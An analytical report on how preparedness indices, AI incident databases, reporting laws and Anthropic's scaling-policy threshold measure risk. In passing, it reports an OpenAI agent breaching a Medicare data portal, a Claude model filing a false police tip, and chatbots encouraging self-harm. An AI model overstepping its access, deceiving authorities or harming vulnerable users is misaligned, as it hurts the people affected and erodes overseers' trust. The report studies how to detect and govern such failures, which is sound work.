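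In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) compared the index scores of 36 OECD members with their pandemic records up to 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of cases that had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The correlation between this ranking and the index ranking was −0.41, so countries with better index ranks tended to do worse.

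| Country | Index score, 2019 | Deaths per million by 15 May 2020 | Performance rank of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 260 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 495 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 75.6 | 326 | 36 |
| Australia | 75.5 | 4 | 2 |
| South Korea | 70.2 | 5 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 4 | 1 |
| Slovakia | 47.9 | 5 | 5 |

The performance ranking has clear faults. It uses a recovery rate of 0.35 per cent for the Netherlands and 124 per cent for New Zealand, so the rate mostly reflects how governments counted recoveries. Iceland came second to last on cases, partly because it had tested far more of its people than any other country. But the top scorers still do poorly when the recovery figures are left out, with the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden in the last five places.

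Other early tests gave similar results. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compared the index with the World Health Organization's (WHO) preparedness assessment. The two scores correlated strongly with each other (0.82), but each had only a weak positive correlation with deaths per million (0.31 and 0.37), so their agreement was not evidence that either would predict deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that by 2022, most published tests had concluded that the index failed its first global trial.

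### Late waves, missing deaths and older populations

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between index scores and death rates reversed during the pandemic in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. It was 0.52 early on, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when higher scores went with fewer deaths. The virus probably reached the well-connected, high-scoring countries first. Data that stop in May 2020 therefore partly reflect how early the virus hit each country rather than how well it coped.

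Worldwide comparisons can also mislead because countries without good laboratories and death registers undercount their deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 100 people per 100,000 and records 90 per cent of the deaths, while a badly prepared one loses 300 and records 10 per cent. The official rates would be 90 and 30, so the better-prepared country would appear to have three times the death rate.

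Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for this in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. They also adjusted for age, since COVID-19 was far deadlier for older people:

mortality ratio = excess deaths / COVID-19 deaths expected if each age group had died at the US rate

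Suppose the US rate is 1 per cent for people over 65 and 0.05 per cent for everyone else. At those rates, expected deaths would be 14,500 in a country with 1 million older and 9 million younger people, and 33,500 in one with 3 million older and 7 million younger people. If each country had 29,000 excess deaths, their crude death rates would be identical, but the ratio would be 2.0 for the younger country and 0.87 for the older one.

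Adjusting for age changed the correlation between index scores and excess deaths from 0.11, which is compatible with no relationship, to −0.39. After also adjusting for national income, Ledesma and colleagues found that each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio lower by 0.21, or about 12 per cent of the world average of 1.79.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) applied the two corrections one at a time. For each 10 per cent increase on the index, reported death rates 300 days into a country's outbreak were 3 per cent higher. After correcting for missing deaths, the rates were 7 per cent lower, and after also correcting for age, they were 10 per cent lower. Only the last figure was close to statistical significance.

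The evidence for a protective link is weaker than the reversal suggests. Ledesma and colleagues took their estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they used estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link disappeared. In countries scoring below 40, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Most of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups use statistical models to estimate the missing figures. If a model infers deaths partly from signs of a weak health system, it will produce a link with preparedness whether or not one exists. So the finding depends heavily on which model is right about the countries with the least data.

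Ledesma and colleagues ran 57 tests, so they set a strict cut-off of 0.0009 for the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link. After allowing for income, the p-value for the overall index was 0.0015, which narrowly missed the cut-off. One could argue, though, that the main test needs no correction for multiple tests. Three of the eight researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index.

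### Preparedness or prosperity?

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. It leaves out countries without complete monthly records to avoid using modelled deaths. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group.

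Combining two groups of countries can produce a trend that exists in neither group. Suppose advanced economies average 58 on the index and have 10 per cent more deaths than normal, while emerging economies average 47 and have 25 per cent more. Even if scores are unrelated to deaths within each group, the combined data will show that a score 11 points higher goes with excess mortality 15 percentage points lower. Jang and colleagues concluded that the index works better as a sign of a country's broader capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

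Preparedness may still reduce deaths, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect. Wealth may also save lives partly by paying for the laboratories and hospitals that the index records. If so, comparing only countries of similar wealth hides some of the benefit of preparedness. But a government that raised its score by writing a new emergency plan should not expect the fall in deaths that the combined data imply.

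The individual categories also suggest that how well a country was governed mattered more than most of its specific preparations for an epidemic. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the risk environment had the strongest correlation with the mortality ratio, at −0.59, compared with −0.25 for detection and −0.34 for response. It was also the only category whose correlation held with the WHO and *Economist* estimates. Jang and colleagues also found that the risk environment mattered most in 2021, followed by early detection.

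### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

Timing, age and missing data do not explain why the United States did worse than its score suggested. After all of Ledesma and colleagues' adjustments, it had only the 41st lowest mortality ratio of 57 high-income countries. They attribute this to a fragmented response, in which states followed different strategies, official rules delayed the use of diagnostic tests, and public messages were inconsistent. The country had the laboratories and plans that raised its score, but it did not use them well. New Zealand ranked only 107th for detection in 2019, yet it controlled the virus with a quick, coordinated response.

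Ledesma and colleagues reply that the index was always an inventory of resources and plans, not a prediction of how a country would act in a crisis. That fairly describes how it was built, but they also conclude that preparing for pandemics is "effective in reducing mortality", which is a claim about results and goes further than a correlation between countries can support. An inventory belongs on a dashboard as a measure of capacity, alongside a separate indicator of whether people use that capacity. Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight capacity from oversight achieved in AI companies for the same reason.

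### A resilience framework for AI

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) adapted this kind of inventory to AI. They argue that the risk from a model depends on where people use it as well as on what it can do, while most safety testing covers only the model. Their framework sorts indicators into vulnerability, the background conditions that make harm more likely or severe; coping capacity, the resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it; and adaptive capacity, the longer-term measures that reduce the risk.

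| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; share of businesses attacked | Hospital beds per person; population density |
| Coping capacity | Security professionals; speed at which organisations install security fixes | Stockpiles of medicines; training for emergency staff |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; software that is secure by design | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term emergency planning |

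A trial of the framework on Australia used public data and took much of the biological half from the Global Health Security Index. Several of the results show high ratings alongside weaker practice. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The health index gives Australia full marks for its epidemiology workforce because the country has at least one field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people. Yet in a survey of six Queensland hospitals, only two had run training for chemical or biological incidents in the past year.

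Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score, and they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no reference state to compare it with and had not collected the same data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, in which a country can place near the top and still be badly prepared if the others are too. Australia came second in the world for its oversight of dangerous biological research with a score of only 50 per cent, and it did not require companies to screen DNA orders before selling.

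Some indicators are also hard to interpret. About 30 per cent of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of about 20 per cent. Australia may suffer more attacks, or its businesses may be better at noticing them. The same ambiguity made well-prepared countries look bad early in the pandemic.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in different countries. That may work for accidents, which happen where people use the model. It works less well for deliberate attacks, because someone in a well-protected country can attack a hospital in a badly protected one. For attacks, the resilience of likely targets matters more than the resilience of the user's country.

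### What companies contribute

Critics of the idea of resilience object that it makes everyone else responsible for adjusting to whatever technology companies release. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this objection and applies the framework to the companies themselves, asking how a company that sells AI agents makes society more or less able to withstand failures. Four of its 16 indicators concern vulnerability, such as how widely the company's agents are used and how much they may do without approval. Four concern coping, such as the means to stop an agent and undo its mistakes. The other eight concern adaptation, including external testing and public reporting of incidents.

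As a trial, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 passages that matched an indicator. Coverage was strongest in areas where resilience also helps to sell products, such as logs of agents' actions, controls on their identity and permissions, and AI tools for cyberdefence. It was weaker where a commitment could cost the company money. Microsoft describes software that blocks risky actions as they happen, but the researchers found no commitment to an emergency shutdown and little on compensating people harmed by an agent. Microsoft's disclosure of incidents was also thin.

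They propose that the number of passages for each indicator could eventually show where a company's governance fits its commercial interests. But a dashboard that counted passages would give a company a higher score for writing at length about weak commitments. In their own results, risk thresholds had the most passages, 25, yet they criticise Microsoft's thresholds because a model that reaches the critical level faces further review, not a ban. Error correction came fourth with 15 passages, but most of these use "remediation" in its cybersecurity sense, such as fixing a vulnerable app, and do not promise to repair harm to people.

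The method measures what Microsoft discloses, and the researchers could not check the company's actual practices. They have also not yet tested whether two people reading the same passages would assign them to the same indicators.

### Governance readiness in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a broader assessment that grades 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, from laws and institutions to incident response. It uses public information up to 31 August 2026. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and most of the report's writing group work at Chinese institutions. Countries get one of five grades on each indicator, from S at the top to D, and an S or an A means that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The report gives no total scores and warns readers not to treat the grades as a ranking.

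| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and recovering from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
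| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Laws and standards are the strongest area, and many of the practical tasks lag behind. The true gap could be wider, because the grades are based on public documents. These show what the law is, but they are much weaker evidence of whether officials could contain a runaway agent. The same method could also underrate a government that keeps good emergency arrangements secret.

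High-income countries score better overall, which raises the question that Jang and colleagues asked about the health index. If rich countries later suffer less harm from AI, the reason may be their governance or their wealth, and the sample is too small to separate the two. With 24 countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.40 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so even the −0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found would have fallen short. Among the 13 high-income countries alone, it would have to exceed 0.55.

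### Testing a score before the disaster

No AI disaster has tested these frameworks as COVID-19 tested the health index, but the arguments over that index show how to prepare a fair test. Researchers should set the scores and choose the measure of harm before the shock. Otherwise they can keep trying data sources until one gives the answer they expected. Both Ledesma and Jang used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic, although Ledesma and colleagues got almost the same results with the 2019 edition. The measure of harm must also be independent of the capacity being tested. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies that cover more of the paper's indicators have fewer or less serious incidents. But a company that logs and discloses its failures well will have more recorded incidents, so good practice could again look harmful.

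Exercises can provide some evidence of preparedness before a real emergency. In April 2026 WHO ran Polaris II, a simulated outbreak in which several countries practised sharing information, mobilising staff and coordinating across borders. A similar exercise for AI could give every country the same scenario, such as an AI agent spreading through hospital computers, and record how many hours each took to detect and stop it. Comparing these times would begin to supply the baseline that Gandhi and colleagues lacked.

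Exercises need to measure performance. The health index already had an indicator for whether countries exercised their response plans, but Ledesma and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between it and the mortality ratio. Even a timed exercise will probably overstate how well participants would respond in a real emergency, since they know when it will start and can have their best people ready.

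It is more realistic to test a preparedness score against smaller shocks, but a score that predicts outcomes in those may still fail in a large one. The health index has passed such a test on data from before COVID-19. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) found that the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases fell by 4.8 per cent for each 10-point rise in the index. Such deaths are common in poor countries every year, so the result may also reflect differences in wealth.

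A better shock would hit many countries at once, in the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Gandhi and colleagues note that it disrupted Australian banks, airlines, media and police, and caused losses of more than A$1 billion. Researchers could compare how quickly similar organisations in different countries restored their machines, and whether those in countries with higher coping capacity scores recovered sooner. They would have to count only affected machines, because a country where few organisations used CrowdStrike would otherwise look resilient. The update was also an accident with a known fix, so recovering from it was easier than fighting off an attacker who adapts.

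Researchers can measure how quickly organisations install security fixes (patching speed) without waiting for a disaster. Software companies publish fixes constantly, and researchers can often tell from outside whether a server connected to the internet has installed one. They can use the same method in every country and don't have to rely on governments to report their own failures. The results would show whether countries with good cybersecurity scores patch faster.

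Patching speed can also be compared directly with a measure of capability, because both are in days. Attackers can study a fix to work out what flaw it repairs, and then attack systems that have not installed it. If the share of unpatched systems halves at a steady rate, then

share still exposed = 2^(−days attackers need / days for half the remaining systems to be patched)

Suppose that every 30 days, half of the systems still without a security fix install it. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, 50 per cent of systems are still exposed when the attack is ready. If AI cuts that time to two days, 95 per cent are still exposed. To get back to 50 per cent, organisations would have to patch 15 times as fast. A national preparedness score based on laws and staff numbers could stay the same throughout.

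For biological risks, testers could place harmless decoy orders with companies that sell synthetic DNA and record how many the screening catches. Such a test is harder to design for loss of control of advanced AI. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding this risk to their framework but left it out because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it.

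## How AI incidents are counted

Incident databases record harm that AI has already done, unlike preparedness scores, which concern harm that may come. Globaïa takes its headline count from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD compiles automatically from the news. AIM held about 18,935 entries on 10 November 2026, but Globaïa's December update still put the total at more than 14,000.

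AIM lists hazards as well as incidents. Hazards are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so, and they made up 5,312 of the 14,530 entries when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues checked AIM for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026).

### From news article to incident

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that identifies incidents from news articles. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities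 or the environment.

The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Finally, the system compares the event's summary with the ten most similar stored summaries, and a model decides whether they belong together.

AIM collects articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so an event that returns to the news can be counted again. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health website in June, but AIM has an entry for the breach dated 10 November, because Australia's prime minister had just announced a new AI regulator in response to it.

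The labels are also broad. In September, AIM recorded two hazards on the same day because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development. In October, it labelled one entry about newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, an incident and another a hazard. It also counts a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years as a hazard. A dashboard that treats every entry as harm would therefore show harm increasing when company heads call for slower development.

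The total rose from about 17,629 on 14 September to 18,579 on 22 October, or 25 entries a day, and then by 19 a day over the next 19 days. The average for the whole period was about 690 entries a month. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a peak of 435 incidents a month in January. If that figure leaves out hazards, and hazards still make up 37 per cent of entries, the recent rate is also about 435 incidents a month. The monthly number of new incidents may therefore have barely changed since January.

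The OECD points out that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is not evidence that AI has become safer. If AI news doubled and incidents and hazards rose by half, their share would fall by a quarter, regardless of how much people used AI.

### A database with human editors

Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs. Editors then decide whether each report describes a distinct event in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The AIID held 1,460 incidents, far fewer than the other database, when Mengesha and colleagues compared the two. Stanford HAI reports that the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

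Human editing reduces duplicates, but the count then depends on what the editors look for. The database added 109 records from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading such batches as a measure of how often harm occurs, because many of the records concern older events. At least 15 of the 148 are about Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local news.

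Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: separate cases involving individuals | 1 | 3 |
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: separate cases involving individuals | 2 | 6 |

AIM had more than six times as many entries for 2025 as the other database but only half as many individual cases. Most of its entries were duplicates or general articles about the problem. Raw counts rose almost tenfold in one database and sixfold in the other, while individual cases tripled in both. Both databases therefore show an increase, but with so few cases, the matching growth rate could be a coincidence.

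AIM and AIID agree less about how common a type of harm is. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected incidents involving children. After they removed duplicates, AIM had 1,143 incidents and AIID had 47, so AIM had about 24 times as many. In the earlier comparison, AIM had only about six times as many incidents overall.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

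The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share recorded

A rise in any of them raises the count. In the invented figures below, the recorded count doubles in four different ways.

| What changes | Uses (millions) | Incidents per million uses | Share recorded | Actual incidents | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
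| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI becomes more harmful | 10 | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| People use AI more | 20 | 100 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Journalists report more | 10 | 100 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Use triples and AI becomes safer | 30 | 67 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |

In the last row, incidents double while use triples, so the rate per use falls by a third even though total harm has doubled. A wider definition can also double the count. If the database began to include hazards, adding 100 of them would increase it from 100 entries to 200 with no change in AI, its use or how incidents are reported.

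The share of AI incidents that gets recorded can change a lot without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was involved, a record must survive, and that record must reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and find it within scope. If 70 per cent of incidents pass each filter, about 12 per cent end up in the database. Raising the pass rate to 80 per cent at every filter increases that to about 26 per cent, which more than doubles the count.

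Some kinds of harm are much more likely to be counted than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risks, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Sudden and dramatic events also get more attention than slow harm. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who formed a relationship with a chatbot over several months before dying by suicide. The death was newsworthy, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot would rarely make the news by itself.

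If these biases stay the same from year to year, they distort the incident count more than the trend. A dashboard can then track growth in one narrowly defined type of incident, provided the database has not changed its methods. AIM changed its methods in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match, so a chart that combines old and new labels could show a false jump.

### When to use the rate and when the total

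Estimating a rate requires measuring use as well as harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for chatbots and self-harm, using OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined that figure with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots and how often OpenAI's models respond badly, and assumed other companies' chatbots behave similarly.

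On these assumptions, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60 to 33 per cent of the total. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in these rough figures and found a 59 per cent probability that use was rising while harm per use was falling. In most of the remaining cases, the trend was too uncertain to classify.

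The incident rate is a better guide than the total number of incidents to whether safeguards are improving or whether one chatbot is safer than another. The total matters more to a crisis line deciding how many counsellors it needs, because a lower rate does not reduce its workload if more people call. A regulator needs both, since a product with a falling rate may still be the largest source of harm in its field.

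Even a rough rate may be impossible to estimate for deliberate attacks. Attackers do not disclose how often they use AI, and failed attempts usually go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. In such cases, a dashboard should show the total and leave the rate blank.

### How long before anyone knows

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting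 and reporting it "unacceptable". Because of these delays, a dashboard published in August would have missed both incidents.

These cases suggest a more useful indicator than the number of incidents:

detection delay = date of detection − date of event

disclosure delay = date of disclosure − date of detection

Slow detection and slow disclosure have different remedies. A company that takes two months to notice what its agent did needs better monitoring, but if it notices within a day and says nothing for two months, the remedy is a stronger duty to report. The two-month figure for Philadelphia covers both delays, so it doesn't show which was longer. A dashboard should also record separately when a company told the victim, the authorities and the public, because the company may have good reason to delay a public announcement until a security flaw is fixed.

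The detection delay can be compared directly with use:

harmful actions before detection = harmful actions per day × detection delay

Suppose a company's agents take five harmful actions a day and the company needs 60 days to notice. By then they have taken 300. If use triples and the rate of harmful actions per use stays the same, the company has to notice within 20 days to keep the total at 300.

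Disclosure delays for recent incidents will always look too short, because the slowest disclosures have yet to happen. Suppose half of incidents come to light after one month and half after seven. Three months after the incidents, only the first half are public, and their average delay is one month instead of the true four. A fairer comparison would include only incidents at least a year old and count how many came to light within, say, 30 days. It would still miss incidents that nobody discovers or discloses. Companies could partly fill that gap with oversight tests, in which they know when the simulated misbehaviour began.

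Companies also have a reason to keep incidents to themselves. McGregor (2026), who founded AIID, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a detailed account of what went wrong could help people sue the company that wrote it. McGregor proposes that companies' lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating new legal liability. This might make products safer, but it would not give outsiders more data.

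### What companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act both require companies to report some incidents. The table gives the main rules in the laws as first adopted.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most advanced models | Companies responsible for high-risk AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
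| What counts | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and some losses of control | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | For high-risk systems, usually 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure; for general-purpose models, "without undue delay" |
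| Who receives reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | National authorities, or the EU AI Office for general-purpose models |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No requirement to combine or publish the reports |

The fixed deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident, so they limit the disclosure delay but not the detection delay. A company with poor monitoring could take a year to notice an incident and still report it on time.

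Both laws also leave out most of what the public databases record. The false tip in Philadelphia and the Medicare breach injured nobody, so neither would clearly count under California's definition. Australia's planned regulator is meant to require that incidents be reported quickly. McGregor describes a bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, that would define a much wider range of AI incidents and create a path to federal reporting.

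Outsiders have no official count of the incidents companies have reported under either law. California's first summary should provide one, but a low number could mean few serious incidents, a narrow definition or poor compliance. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

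The content of incident reports matters as well as their number. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which helps identify trends but not causes. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies would instead report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. If authorities published just the dates from such reports, researchers could calculate both delays.

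### Near misses and rare catastrophes

Harm counts are lagging indicators, and they provide very little evidence about the risk of events that have never happened. Suppose AI has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and four years pass without one. At 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only annual chances above about 53 per cent, since at 53 per cent there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of four safe years. More capable models could also raise the risk, making earlier years a poor guide to the next.

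Near misses, in which something went wrong but a safeguard or luck prevented serious harm, are more common and so provide more data. If every catastrophe would first have to get past the same final safeguard, then

expected catastrophes = times only the final safeguard is left × chance that it fails

With 10 such cases a year and a 1 per cent chance that the final safeguard fails in each, a catastrophe would occur about every ten years on average. At 30 cases a year, it would occur about every three years, even though the harm count might still be zero. The chance of failure is hard to estimate because the final safeguard may have held only against weak attempts.

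AIM's hazards are a poor substitute for near misses because they include forecasts, warnings and policy disputes. A useful near-miss report would describe an actual failure, what stopped it and how close it came to causing harm. McGregor attributes aviation's success to a blameless culture, in which people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a repeat rather than punish them. Near-miss counts rise when people become more willing to report, so an early rise under such a system would be welcome.

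Insurers could supply some of the missing data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes combining public incident reports with insurers' private data on claims and near misses, in standard formats. It cites as a precedent a project that used malpractice claims against anaesthetists to develop new safety measures, which also reduced their premiums. Insurers know how many customers they cover and how many make claims, so they could calculate rates that news databases can't provide. But they would have to agree to share the data, and according to the paper, governments may need to require disclosure or protect companies that share information.

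## Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research

Incident counts rise only after something has gone wrong. AI companies' safety policies are meant to prompt action earlier by stating in advance which safeguards a company needs once its models reach a certain capability. Each policy therefore contains a pair of dashboard indicators, with the capability on the load side and the safeguards on the margin side. It also contains a trigger, a threshold with a stated action attached.

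An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* paired capabilities with safeguards in a simple way. Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were well short of the next threshold, or if they had passed it and the company had put the required safeguards in place.

### From a risk tolerance to a required safeguard

Campos and others (2025) proposed a more exact version that draws on risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking. Stelling and colleagues based their scoring of company policies on it. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is one for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level. The company derives both levels from its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept.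 If it cannot reach the required level of control, it pauses development or deployment.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to carry out an attack, and the company's tolerance is one successful attack a year. The risk indicator is the share of attempts that would succeed with the model's help, and the control indicator is the share that the safeguards stop. Then

required share stopped = 1 − tolerance / (attempts × success rate)

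| Success rate with the model's help | Successful attacks without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0% |
| 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 5% | 50 | 98% |

Companies test their models only at intervals, so a success rate measured at 1 per cent could rise well above that before the next test. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" below the level of concern in its Frontier Safety Framework, so that a model sets off the alert before it reaches that level. If the level of concern were a 5 per cent success rate and the rate doubled every six months, a company that tested every three months would have to set the alert at 3.5 per cent or lower.

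Setting such a margin requires a forecast of how fast capability will grow. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training, but Anthropic (2026) reports that its tests could not support confident forecasts, so staff relied on observation and rough estimates.

Real policies are much less exact than the example. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no method for measuring them.

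### How the threshold has changed

Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research because faster research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. It has rewritten the threshold several times.

| Date | Test for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Early checkpoint: a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours |
| March 2025 | Two levels: full automation of entry-level research work, and dramatic acceleration of progress |
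| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified: the doubling refers to AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress |

The Anthropic checkpoint of 2024 was the easiest for outsiders to check. METR's 17-hour estimate of task length is already well beyond it.

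Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the July wording of the threshold. The first way to meet it is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. That appears some way off, since Claude leads only 26 per cent of the company's research work.

The dispute concerns the second way, a doubling in the pace of progress. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

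Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of gains into one, an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one.

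Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple that pace with the same computing power, researchers would have to get nine times as much done. If they only doubled their output, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. But anyone who took the February wording to mean doubled productivity would have expected Anthropic to reach the threshold much sooner.

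### What crossing the threshold requires

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, which it had already started by April, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Its own testers should become better at getting past its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to find flaws through its bug bounty programmes. It will publish reports on all this work, subject to external review.

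Of the technical measures, only the target for testers sets a measurable level. One way to measure it would be to give both groups the same safeguards and count the flaws each finds. The threshold therefore pairs a numerical risk indicator, a doubling, with control indicators that mostly have no number.

The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will not commit to following these recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The argument is reasonable, but crossing the threshold therefore no longer commits Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fall short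 of the standard it considers safe for the industry.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, anticipated that moving away from hard commitments would upset some people. It pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, including when its competitors had not made similar commitments. That is true, but a company that has to revise a hard commitment before breaking it at least makes the change visible.

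### A survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, the ability to automate entry-level research. It acknowledged that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its risk report that month, it concluded that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

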